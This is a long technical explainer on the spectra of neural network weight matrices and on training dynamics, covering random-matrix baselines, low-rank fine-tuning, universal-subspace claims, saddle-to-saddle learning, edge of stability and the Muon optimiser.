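### What a matrix looks like before training

Training starts from random numbers, so a random matrix is the natural baseline. Suppose an n × m matrix, with n at least as large as m, has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the matrix is large, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that practically all of its singular values lie between two edges,

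$$\nu_\pm=\sigma\sqrt{n}\left(1\pm\sqrt{m/n}\right),$$

and that their density between the edges is

$$P(\nu)=\frac{1}{\pi m\sigma^2\nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}.$$

For a 4096 × 1024 matrix whose entries have a spread of 0.02, σ√n is 0.02 · 64 = 1.28 and √(m/n) is 1/2. The edges are therefore 0.64 and 1.92. Such a matrix is nowhere near low rank, since its weakest direction is still a third as strong as its strongest. (For a square matrix the lower edge is zero.)

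After training, a singular value outside the edges is a sign that the matrix has learned something, but a matrix can also learn something while its whole spectrum stays inside them. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) treats a trained matrix as a low-rank signal plus random noise. In this model, a signal term produces a singular value outside the edges only if its strength exceeds σ√n·(m/n)^(1/4), which is about 0.91 in the example. A learned term of strength 0.8 would leave the top of the spectrum unchanged at 1.92.

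In small image classifiers, the signal can be very low rank. Nishikawa and colleagues found that only 10 of the 4,096 singular values in one layer of AlexNet, an early image network, lay above the upper edge after training on CIFAR-10. This may be because CIFAR-10 has ten classes. *Neural Rank Collapse* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) links low rank in networks with activation functions to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, and to small variation within each class. If all dog pictures produce nearly the same activations, and the same holds for the other nine classes, the layer needs only about ten directions to separate the classes. A language model must distinguish tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so there is less reason to expect such a small number there.

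Larger networks often don't fit the picture of a few strong terms above a bulk of noise. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes heavy-tailed spectra, in which the large singular values thin out gradually, as one of the most common properties of deep networks. A heavy-tailed spectrum has no gap separating strong terms from noise, so the matrix has no obvious rank. Nishikawa and colleagues chose networks for which an earlier statistical test had ruled out heavy tails.

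### Both ends of the spectrum

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison of language models with the random baseline, covering BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the query matrices had many singular values above the upper edge, while the attention output matrices stayed close to the random form. Surprisingly, some matrices, especially in the MLP layers, also had singular values below the lower edge, where a random matrix of that shape has none.

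To test whether these outliers reflected learning, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and computed the main directions in which the activations entering each matrix vary. They then found each singular vector's largest cosine with any of those directions. In one MLP input matrix of BERT, singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum scored above 0.5, while those in between scored much lower. A random direction in BERT's 768-dimensional space would score about 0.12. In Pythia, the overlap at the top of the spectrum appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, but that at the bottom developed only late in training.

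A direction with a small singular value can still matter, because an SVD doesn't account for which inputs occur. Suppose training has reduced one singular value in the earlier example to 0.3, and typical activations extend 10 units along its reading direction. The output then has length 3. A direction with a singular value of 1.5, along which activations extend only half a unit, produces an output of length 0.75. Truncating the SVD would delete the first direction and keep the second, even though the first produces the larger output.

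Staats and colleagues tested this by deleting a tenth of the singular values at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of one type. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage for every type. In the MLP matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting a tenth from the middle did. Compressing these matrices the usual way, by dropping the smallest singular values first, therefore removes some values that matter more than others it keeps.

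They also found that a random-looking matrix can be indispensable. They trained two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. Then they deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. The ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 50%, but the accuracy of the one with frozen layers fell from 46% to chance. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the later layers had adapted to the fine details of their output.

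### When deleting small singular values helps

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, had reported a seemingly opposite result. Their method, LASER, replaces one weight matrix with its best approximation of a much lower rank, without further training. On factual questions, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, a single replacement raised the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 13.3% to 24.1%. The best cuts were in the MLP layers of later blocks and often removed well over 90% of the singular terms, while cuts to early MLP layers hurt performance.

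The gains came mostly on facts that were rare in the training data. Before LASER was applied, GPT-J often answered questions about these facts with a common word like "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak terms that LASER deletes, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language. They guess that the strong and weak terms lead to different answers, and that combining them produces a common word.

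Staats and colleagues propose that the order of deletion and fine-tuning explains the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues deleted singular values from models that had not been fine-tuned, whereas an earlier study that found small singular values essential had fine-tuned its models first. Staats and colleagues tested this idea on BERT with a set of yes/no questions. Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs when they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, but dropped sharply when they deleted them afterwards. According to the conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

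This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Fine-tuning after the cut can repair the damage, so the experiment can't show whether the small values did not matter yet or the network recovered from losing them. In Pythia, deleting the smallest values from the MLP matrices did harm without any fine-tuning.

The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. Sharma and colleagues searched over many combinations of matrix, layer and rank, and kept the one that did best on a validation set. Their result shows that lowering the rank of some matrix improves performance on some task. It can still be true that removing the small singular values from most matrices makes the network worse. The benefit also varied a lot. On the same facts, Llama 2 improved only from 35.6% to 37.6%, and on another question set GPT-J went from 19.6% to 19.5%. LASER also made GPT-J slightly worse by the measure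 Staats and colleagues used for Pythia, perplexity on ordinary text, which rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when the cut was in an MLP input matrix.

Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning small singular values from an aligned model could erase its alignment. They did not test this, and their fine-tuning task was unrelated to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2026) looked for a separate part of weight space responsible for safe behaviour and found none. The subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour in general. If this is right, careless pruning could well damage safety, but it would probably damage other abilities too.

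### Activations are often lower rank than weights

The evidence for low rank is clearer in the activations than in the weights. A 2023 study by Hao Yu and Jianxin Wu, which Staats and colleagues cite, found that transformers' activations often have low rank although their weight matrices do not. A 2026 study of mixture-of-experts models, which Kaushik and colleagues discuss in a paper on shared subspaces, similarly found that the outputs of the expert layers were concentrated in a few directions although the weights were nearly full rank.

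One can often compress a full-rank weight matrix W a great deal by first looking at the inputs it receives. If those inputs stay close to a k-dimensional subspace, and P is the matrix that projects onto it, then WP has rank at most k and gives almost the same outputs as W. The compressed matrix is only reliable for similar data, though. A direction that hardly varies in ordinary text may still determine the output in a rare case, and rare cases may be the important ones for someone checking a model's safety.

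### Fine-tuning with two thin matrices

Fine-tuning is where low rank has had the most practical success. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), engineers leave the pretrained matrix W unchanged and train only an addition to it,

$$W'=W+\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W=BA,$$

where B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × d matrix and r is small. (Most versions also multiply BA by a constant.) For d = 4096 and r = 16, A and B together contain 2 · 4096 · 16 = 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W, or less than 1%. B starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the pretrained model. The rank limit applies to the change, and W′ normally has full rank, like the sum at the start of this section.

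Researchers disputed for years whether such a small change can match ordinary fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and the learning rate tuned separately for each setting. On small and medium-sized sets of example answers, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. With more data, low-rank versions fell behind at a point that depended on their rank, as one would expect if they were running out of capacity. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches of examples, and raising the rank did not help.

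LoRA's performance depended heavily on which matrices received the additions. Applying LoRA only to the attention layers worked less well than applying it only to the MLP layers, even when the attention version had slightly more trainable parameters (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion). Applying it to both worked no better than applying it to the MLP layers alone.

In reinforcement learning, where the model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for correct answers, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines explains this by counting information. If each attempt yields about one bit, right or wrong, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable numbers, which is more than enough to hold that information. This argument is about the capacity needed to store what the model learns from rewards. It does not imply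 that mathematical reasoning itself is rank 1, since most of that ability was already in W.

These results show that a low-rank change is often sufficient, but not that full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit, makes one. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) examined the change made by full fine-tuning in three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The change was not low rank in the sense that its spectrum was spread broadly over many singular values. Yet keeping only the terms with the largest singular values lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on four classification tasks, so most of the useful part of the change was low rank for these tasks. Discarding the rest also made the models rely less on misleading cues that happened to go with the right answer in training.

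LoRA and full fine-tuning can also reach equal accuracy while changing the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. After full fine-tuning, the top singular vectors closely matched pretrained ones. After LoRA, some of the top ten matched no pretrained singular vector, and the paper calls these "intruder dimensions". They might arise because a new direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions can be almost perpendicular to each existing singular vector. If training concentrates a large change in that direction, it becomes one of the top singular vectors. Intruder dimensions grew during training, but they were absent in a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics using LoRA with a rank of 2,048.

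Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning mainly by loss and reward on the training task and on related tests. Neither measure would detect a change in how the model behaves elsewhere. So the two findings are compatible, and what researchers see when they inspect fine-tuned weights is likely to depend on the fine-tuning method. An intruder dimension may be easy to spot because LoRA restricts the change to a few directions, which full fine-tuning does not.

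### Do separately trained models share a subspace?

The most ambitious claim is that networks with the same architecture converge to shared low-dimensional subspaces, regardless of their initialisation, task or domain. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) drew this conclusion in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* after analysing more than 1,200 models. For each layer, they stacked the weights of all the models, subtracted an average and found the directions that accounted for most of the remaining variation. They then rebuilt individual models using only those directions.

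Vision transformers from the collection, rebuilt with 16 directions per layer, scored 94.1% on average, compared with 94.4% for the originals. Five vision transformers that were not used to find the directions scored 87.8%, down from 91.3%. Storing the whole collection this way took about a hundredth of the memory.

But most of these models may not have been independent. Models fine-tuned from the same public model start from the same weights, and they could share a subspace for that reason alone.

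| Collection | Models | Where training started |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA additions for Mistral-7B | 500 | The same base model |
| Vision transformers | About 500 | Public models, taken without filtering |
| GPT-2 | 177 | Public models, including a long series from one user |
| LLaMA3-8B | 50 | Fine-tuned models |
| Flan-T5 | 8 | Fine-tuned models |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Some from scratch, a few fine-tuned |
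| Generators of 3D shapes | 20 | Random weights |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | Random weights |

Fine-tuning moves weights very little. *CERSA* (2026) reports that the main subspaces of pretrained and fine-tuned matrices were more than 99.5% similar on every task tested. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-4B and its official fine-tuned versions score at least 0.998 on four measures of similarity, but only about 0.2 on a fifth that is more sensitive to directions.

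How much this matters depends on which average one subtracts. Suppose the entries of the pretrained matrix have a typical size of 0.02 and fine-tuning changes them by about 0.0002. The pretrained matrix accounts for about 99.99% of the sum of squares in every model. Subtracting the average of all the models' matrices would remove the pretrained matrix and leave only the differences between models. But the algorithm of Kaushik and colleagues, in its simplest form, subtracts a single average vector from all the rows or columns, which leaves most of the pretrained matrix in place. The directions it finds would then largely be those of the pretrained matrix, which the fine-tuned models share because they all started from it.

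A common starting point could even explain shared directions among the differences. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, each training example moves them in a direction that depends on the gradient at the starting weights. The changes in all the models are therefore combinations of the same set of gradients, and a different starting point would give a different set. Kaushik and colleagues prove a version of this correspondence for idealised models with a common start, but they say explicitly that it does not prove universality.

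The Mistral collection doesn't require subtracting the base model, because LoRA stores the change separately. But the factors B and A are not unique, since replacing B by BR and A by R⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix R, leaves BA unchanged. Kaushik and colleagues analysed the stored factors and acknowledge that their result describes these factors, not the change itself. If the training runs also used the same random seed, the A matrices would have been identical at the start. The number of models needed is another reason for caution. On nine held-out tasks, directions taken from 50 LoRA models scored 55.8, compared with 73.7 for ordinary LoRA, and it took 250 models to reach 71.9. If a handful of directions captured nearly all of what the models learned, one would expect 50 models to come closer.

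Models that start from the same weights can still change in unrelated directions. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with six different objectives. Three of the objectives, which all train the model to imitate good answers, produced nearly the same weight change, with cosine similarities of at least 0.97. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed the weights in a subspace perpendicular to that change and gave the most accurate model. Any subspace that trained models share must therefore partly reflect similar training.

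Distinguishing convergence from common ancestry requires models trained from different random weights, as the nine ResNet-50 classifiers were. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt each of five models from directions found in the other eight, and average accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 77.9%. But the directions describe much smaller objects than a layer's weight matrix. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over an image, and the analysis treats each kernel as a separate vector. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine numbers, so the "universal subspace" is a subspace of a nine-dimensional space. Many kernels in a ResNet-50 are 1 × 1, and a single number leaves nothing to compress. Small kernels do take similar shapes across very different images, but researchers have known since 2012 that image networks learn similar edge detectors in their first layer. We can infer little from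 this similarity about matrices with thousands of rows and columns. The StyleGAN2 test has the same limitation because it also used 3 × 3 kernels.

The 3D generators are closer to a fair test, because they were trained from scratch and the analysis used their full matrices. The rebuilt models stayed close to the originals on average, but their mean error against the true shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087. They also kept as many directions as were needed to cover 95% of the variance, and that number may not be small.

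There is reason to doubt that independently trained transformers share a subspace at all. The choice of basis for the residual stream is arbitrary, so two models could do exactly the same thing with their weights in different subspaces. A convincing test would train many transformers from different random seeds, align their coordinates as well as possible, and then look for common directions. None of the collections provides this. *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (2026), which is sympathetic to the idea, calls the evidence "still preliminary". The results for fine-tuned models are useful for storing and combining those models, but they give no good reason to think a direction found in one company's model will mean anything in another's.

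## What do linear models explain about training?

The spectrum of a finished weight matrix doesn't show why training would favour a few strong directions. The best-understood explanation comes from deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers without activation functions that nobody uses in practice. A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently because its output depends on products of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network trains, under assumptions that make the equations solvable.

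### Learning one singular term at a time

Gradient descent, the basic training method, reduces the loss, a single number that measures the network's error on the training data. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. For a network y = W₂W₁x with squared error and suitable inputs, training depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. The SVD of this matrix splits the task into modes. Each mode links one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value s is the strength of the link that the network has to learn.

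For a single mode, W₁ contributes one weight p and W₂ one weight q, so the network's current strength is a = pq and the loss is ½(s − pq)². With very small steps, gradient descent follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=q\,(s-pq),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=p\,(s-pq).$$

By the product rule, a changes at the rate (p² + q²)(s − a). If p and q start out equal they stay equal, so p² and q² both equal a, and

$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a),\qquad a(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/a_0-1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

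where a₀ is the starting strength. The factor (s − a) slows learning near the target. The factor a slows it at the start, because neither layer can learn much while the other is close to zero. The strength therefore stays small for a while, rises quickly and levels off. It reaches half its final value at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). With a₀ = 0.01, a mode of size 4 gets there at time 0.75 and a mode of size 1 at time 2.30. At time 0.75, the weaker mode has reached only about 4% of its final strength. A single matrix shows no such order. Its modes follow da/dt = s − a, and both reach the halfway point at about 0.69.

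The loss of a deep linear network therefore falls in steps, with a plateau before each drop. If the target is the matrix M from the first section, the network first learns the stronger of its two rank-1 terms and later adds the weaker one. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a general version, in which each plateau corresponds to a truncated SVD of the target and each drop adds one more singular term. The singular vectors settle early, while the singular values are still tiny. On each plateau the weights pass close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum, so researchers call the process "saddle-to-saddle" dynamics. A smaller starting value separates the steps further. With a₀ = 0.0001, the two halfway times become 1.32 and 4.61.

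This is one reason trained weights might be low rank, but the network later learns the weaker terms too if the data contain them and training lasts long enough.

The derivation assumes small starting weights, layers that start balanced (p = q) and aligned with the singular vectors, and whitened inputs, which vary equally in all directions. It also assumes very small steps and exact gradients. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) tested SGD on a six-layer linear network whose target had five singular values. The network still learned them from largest to smallest, but each took longer.

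### Does the pattern survive activation functions?

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the theory to networks with ReLU, convolutions and attention. It proves that if a small network would stop learning at some solution, the gradient at that solution is also zero in any wider network of the same design. Training can therefore slow down when a wide network is near a solution that needs only one hidden neuron, before the network moves on to one that needs two. In this way, linear networks learn solutions of increasing rank, ReLU networks learn solutions with more folds, and attention models learn solutions that use more heads.

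The order of learning has different causes in different networks. In a linear network it comes from the data, through the singular values. In the attention models that Zhang and colleagues analysed, which have no softmax, it comes from the random starting weights. The equation dv/dt = v² is a simple example of similar growth, in which v grows faster as it gets larger. Starting from 0.02, v reaches 1 at time 49, when a rival that started from 0.01 has only reached about 0.02. In the same way, the attention head that starts largest is the first to grow rapidly. Simulations confirmed the predictions that follow from this difference between the networks. Making all the singular values equal removed the later plateaus from linear networks but only shortened those of attention models. Adding units sped up the attention models but not the linear networks.

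Zhang and colleagues analysed the dynamics only for two-layer networks. Tanh networks probably don't follow the pattern in general, and networks that start from large random weights generally don't. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the best direction for leaving the starting point in deep ReLU networks whose weights start near zero. In that direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ exceeds every other by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 at layer 16. This is a fairly mild preference for low rank, and the result covers only the beginning of training.

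Evidence from practical networks is more indirect. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked singular values and vectors during the training of image classifiers, image generators, speech recognisers and language models, and found that the top singular vectors stabilise earlier than the rest. This matches the order Staats and colleagues observed in Pythia. Both observations fit the linear theory, but other theories could also explain why strong patterns come first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that researchers have not fully established a link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers. It adds that a sudden drop in loss does not imply a sudden change in any single component.

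### The same function with different weights

Deep linear networks can also help us study which of many equivalent solutions training reaches. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the form f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x to return its input, with random noise in the targets. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task, but so does any pair of layers that undo each other. In one dimension, where each layer multiplies its input by a single number, 2 and ½ work as well as 1 and 1.

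All these solutions have the same average loss, but SGD moved towards particular ones. In one dimension, it quickly reached a pair of numbers with product 1, then drifted slowly towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the gradients from single examples are smallest on average. In higher dimensions, if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the predicted singular values of the first layer I + W₁ are the fourth roots of the noise variances. A direction with 16 times the noise variance gets twice the singular value, and the second layer cancels the difference. The trained networks closely matched this prediction.

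The network as a whole amplifies nothing, and the first layer's spectrum reflects noise in the training targets. Someone who looked only at that spectrum might wrongly conclude that the network amplifies some directions because they matter more. Although this result comes from a toy model, it is a serious warning for the single-matrix methods described earlier. A small change in design can remove the effect. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, which is also how low-rank fine-tuning stores its changes, the weights went to zero.

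### How large a step can training take?

The learning rate η sets the size of each gradient descent step. How large η can be depends on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes this curvature. It is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector.

If the loss is exactly quadratic, with a minimum at w*, each step changes the weights' distance from the minimum according to

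$$w_{t+1}-w^{*}=(I-\eta H)(w_t-w^{*}).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is positive, the distance shrinks only when λ is below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, so the weights converge, swinging from side to side along the steeper direction. At η = 0.11 the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, so the swings along the steeper direction grow by 20% per step and are more than six times as large after ten steps.

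The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, but near any point a quadratic with the same gradient and Hessian approximates it. On that quadratic, gradient descent with learning rate η is unstable when the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, exceeds 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that training can succeed without staying below this limit. They computed the gradient from all training examples at every step, so random noise was not the cause. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it kept rising. In one small image classifier with η = 0.01, it reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing along the top eigenvector, as the quadratic model predicts. After about 215 steps, the loss jumped, but the sharpness then settled at or just above 200, and the loss continued to fall over the long run, though not at every step.

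This regime is called the edge of stability. Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 let the sharpness rise again until it reached the new limit of 300, which shows that the learning rate had been limiting it. Staying below the limit throughout training requires very small steps, which makes training slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate low enough to stay below the limit and 1,000 steps at a higher one. In a larger image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the limit would have required a learning rate η below about 0.0009.

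### Why training does not blow up

A quadratic model can't explain the recovery because its curvature never changes. The simplest loss that can is L(x, y) = ½yx², where the curvature in the x direction is y. The gradient in the y direction is ½x², which is positive whether x is positive or negative, so every swing lowers y. When η = 0.1, the limit is 20. From a start at x = 1 and y = 21, the swings would grow by 10% per step forever if y stayed fixed. Because y falls, they grow to about 1.8 in ten steps, by which time y has dropped to 19.9, and then they shrink.

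Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an earlier argument of this kind for general losses. Suppose the weights swing by an amount x along the top eigenvector u around a central point, and write S for the sharpness. Expanding the loss to third order, one order beyond the Hessian, gives the gradient

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+x\,S\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

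Over a full swing, the middle term cancels because x is positive half the time and negative the other half, but the last term remains because x² is never negative. Gradient descent therefore reduces both the loss and the sharpness on average, and larger swings reduce the sharpness faster. An equation for the smoothed path of training, derived from this average, accurately predicted the loss curves of several practical architectures.

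Their equation covers only training on all examples at once, and its derivation is informal. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the value 2/η differently, by adding up the changes in loss from step to step. Neither derivation explains why the sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that it rises only if the level at which it would settle is higher than its starting level and the learning rate allows the rise.

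The limit is different for language models because engineers usually train them with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step size separately for every weight. According to *Taming Curvature* (2026), the limit for Adam with its usual momentum setting is about 38/η, with curvature measured after this adjustment. Until recently, researchers had checked the theory only on models with up to about 25 million parameters.

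In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at different learning rates. In a typical case, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, although the real network would have trained normally at both. Most runs spent much of their time at this edge of stability. They left it when the learning rate fell far enough, as it usually does towards the end of training. Runs with small batches never settled there.

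This result first required correcting for another failure of the quadratic model. The Hessian always had some negative eigenvalues, and along a direction with eigenvalue −λ the distance grows by a factor of 1 + ηλ at every step, whatever the learning rate. After the first phase of training, the negative curvature was at most a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature, but it still made the uncorrected model diverge while the real network trained normally. Eigenvalues locate the limit quite well even in language models, but predicting what happens at the limit requires the nonlinear terms the Hessian leaves out.

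### Networks that are nearly linear in their weights

Deep linear networks remove the activation functions. Another idealisation keeps them but makes the network extremely wide. Around its starting weights w₀, any smooth network satisfies

$$f(w;x)\approx f(w_0;x)+\nabla_wf(w_0;x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The gradient here is a list of functions of the input x, one for each weight. These functions can be highly nonlinear in x, but they stay fixed during training. Training only decides how much of each to add, which is linear regression. The dot product of the gradients for two inputs,

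$$K(x,x')=\nabla_wf(w_0;x)\cdot\nabla_wf(w_0;x'),$$

is called the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x.

The approximation gets better with width because each weight has to move less. Take 10,000 hidden units with the output

$$f=\tfrac{1}{100}\sum_i v_iu_ix,$$

where every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at 1 or −1, and set x = 1. Moving each of the 20,000 weights by 0.01 in the direction that helps adds 2 to the linear estimate of the output. The error of that estimate comes from products of two small changes, and together they contribute at most 0.01. Zhu, Liu and Belkin (2022), in *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture*, proved that a network of almost any layout behaves like this. Within a fixed distance of the starting weights, the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width,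 so a network needs to be about 100 times wider to make it ten times smaller.

Their guarantee is weak for deep networks, however, because the error bound includes the distance raised to the square of the number of layers. At distance 2 with ten layers, this factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The true error may be far smaller, but the theorem alone doesn't show that any network in use is wide enough.

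When the kernel stays fixed, its eigenvalues determine how fast the network learns. With squared error, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ shrinks as e^(−κt), so it halves every 0.17 units of time for κ = 4 and every 0.69 for κ = 1. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains that the kernels of common architectures strongly favour simple functions. Both theories therefore predict that a network learns simple patterns first, but the kernel theory predicts that the error falls smoothly, while in deep linear networks it falls in steps. The size of the starting weights affects which description fits. As Zhang and colleagues increased the starting weights, the plateaus between steps gradually became shorter.

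The kernel theory fails as a general account of deep learning because a network's internal features don't change in the limit of infinite width. In the example above, training changes each hidden unit's weight by only 1%. These 10,000 tiny changes add up to a large change in the output, but each unit still computes practically the same function, so a unit that doesn't respond to cars at the start won't respond to them at the end. If real networks behaved this way, pretraining would give them no new features for later tasks to build on, but engineers pretrain models precisely because they acquire reusable features. The readable singular vectors in GPT-2 are also evidence that training changes features, since random matrices lack them.

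In the infinite-width limit, the Hessian of the loss hardly changes during training, so its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, can't rise much. In 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that wider networks sharpened less, as the theory predicts, but the sharpness of one image network still rose about 350-fold. The theory seems correct about the infinite-width limit, but ordinary networks are far from that limit. The theory may describe short fine-tuning better, because the weights move only a little.

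### Muon, an optimiser built on singular values

The linear theory of training also helps to explain a method that engineers use on large models. Muon is an optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, describe it as follows. For each weight matrix, Muon takes the gradient, combined with those from earlier steps, and considers its SVD, G = USVᵀ. It then discards the singular values and subtracts a multiple of UVᵀ from the weights, so the change has the same strength in every direction that the gradient contains. If the gradient were the matrix M from earlier, the result would be

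$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.89&-0.45\\0.45&0.89\end{pmatrix}.$$

The directions are the same, but the singular values have changed from 6.7 and 2.2 to 1 and 1.

Computing an SVD at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, using a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. The simplest version scales the matrix down and then repeatedly replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. This leaves the singular vectors unchanged and turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. After a few rounds, the singular values are close to one, but not exactly one.

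In a deep linear network, this simplified version of Muon removes the cause of the plateaus. Both weights of a mode, p and q, grow at a constant rate, regardless of how small they are or how strong the mode is. Starting from almost zero, p and q both equal t at time t, so their product a is t², and a mode of size s is complete at time √s. A mode of size 1 finishes at time 1 and a mode of size 4 at time 2. The weaker mode therefore finishes first, which reverses the order under ordinary gradient descent.

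Muon became popular after it did very well in a competition to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. According to Dragutinović and colleagues, it is now one of the new default optimisers, and DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, was trained with it. This shows that Muon works at scale, but not how much of its speed there comes from avoiding saddle points.

Muon's speed may come with worse generalization. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings, all of which followed the same simple rule. With SGD, the network learned a hidden matrix of rank about 4, the true dimension of the task, and answered correctly on the unseen pairings. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings just as well but failed on the others, and its hidden matrix had a much higher effective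 rank. A small transformer trained to count around a circle of eight numbers with various step sizes also did worse with full Muon than with SGD on a step size missing from the training data.

But learning the strongest pattern first does not always help. In another experiment, image networks were trained on handwritten digits, each with an extra pixel that gave away the answer. When the pixel was faint, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit for longer than the one trained with Muon, and was more accurate on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, it became the stronger pattern and Muon did better. These experiments were all small, and SGD is not practical for large language models because it becomes unstable at that scale. Still, the results suggest that the optimiser partly determines the rank of the learned weights, so findings about spectra in older models such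 as GPT-2 may not carry over to models trained with Muon.

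## Why is it not enough to study the matrices one at a time?

The layers of a neural network would depend on one another even if every step were linear, and linear algebra could describe that dependence completely. It falls short only because of the activation functions between the matrices. People who doubt that linear algebra can explain neural networks often treat dependence and nonlinearity as one problem when they object that the layers depend on one another through nonlinear functions.

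### Two matrices that pass a signal and a product that doesn't

Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose A and B are 2×2 matrices, where A keeps the first coordinate of its input and sets the second to zero, and B does the reverse. Both have singular values 1 and 0. Applying A twice gives the same result as applying it once, but applying A and then B always gives zero, because A deletes the coordinate that B keeps. The singular values of the individual matrices therefore can't show whether a signal survives two layers.

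That depends on how the directions line up. Suppose the SVD of W₁ has terms that read along $v_k$, write along $u_k$ and have strength $s_k$, while the terms of W₂ read along $q_l$, write along $p_l$ and have strength $t_l$. Then

$$W_2W_1=\sum_{k,l}t_l\,(q_l\cdot u_k)\,s_k\;p_lv_k^{T}.$$

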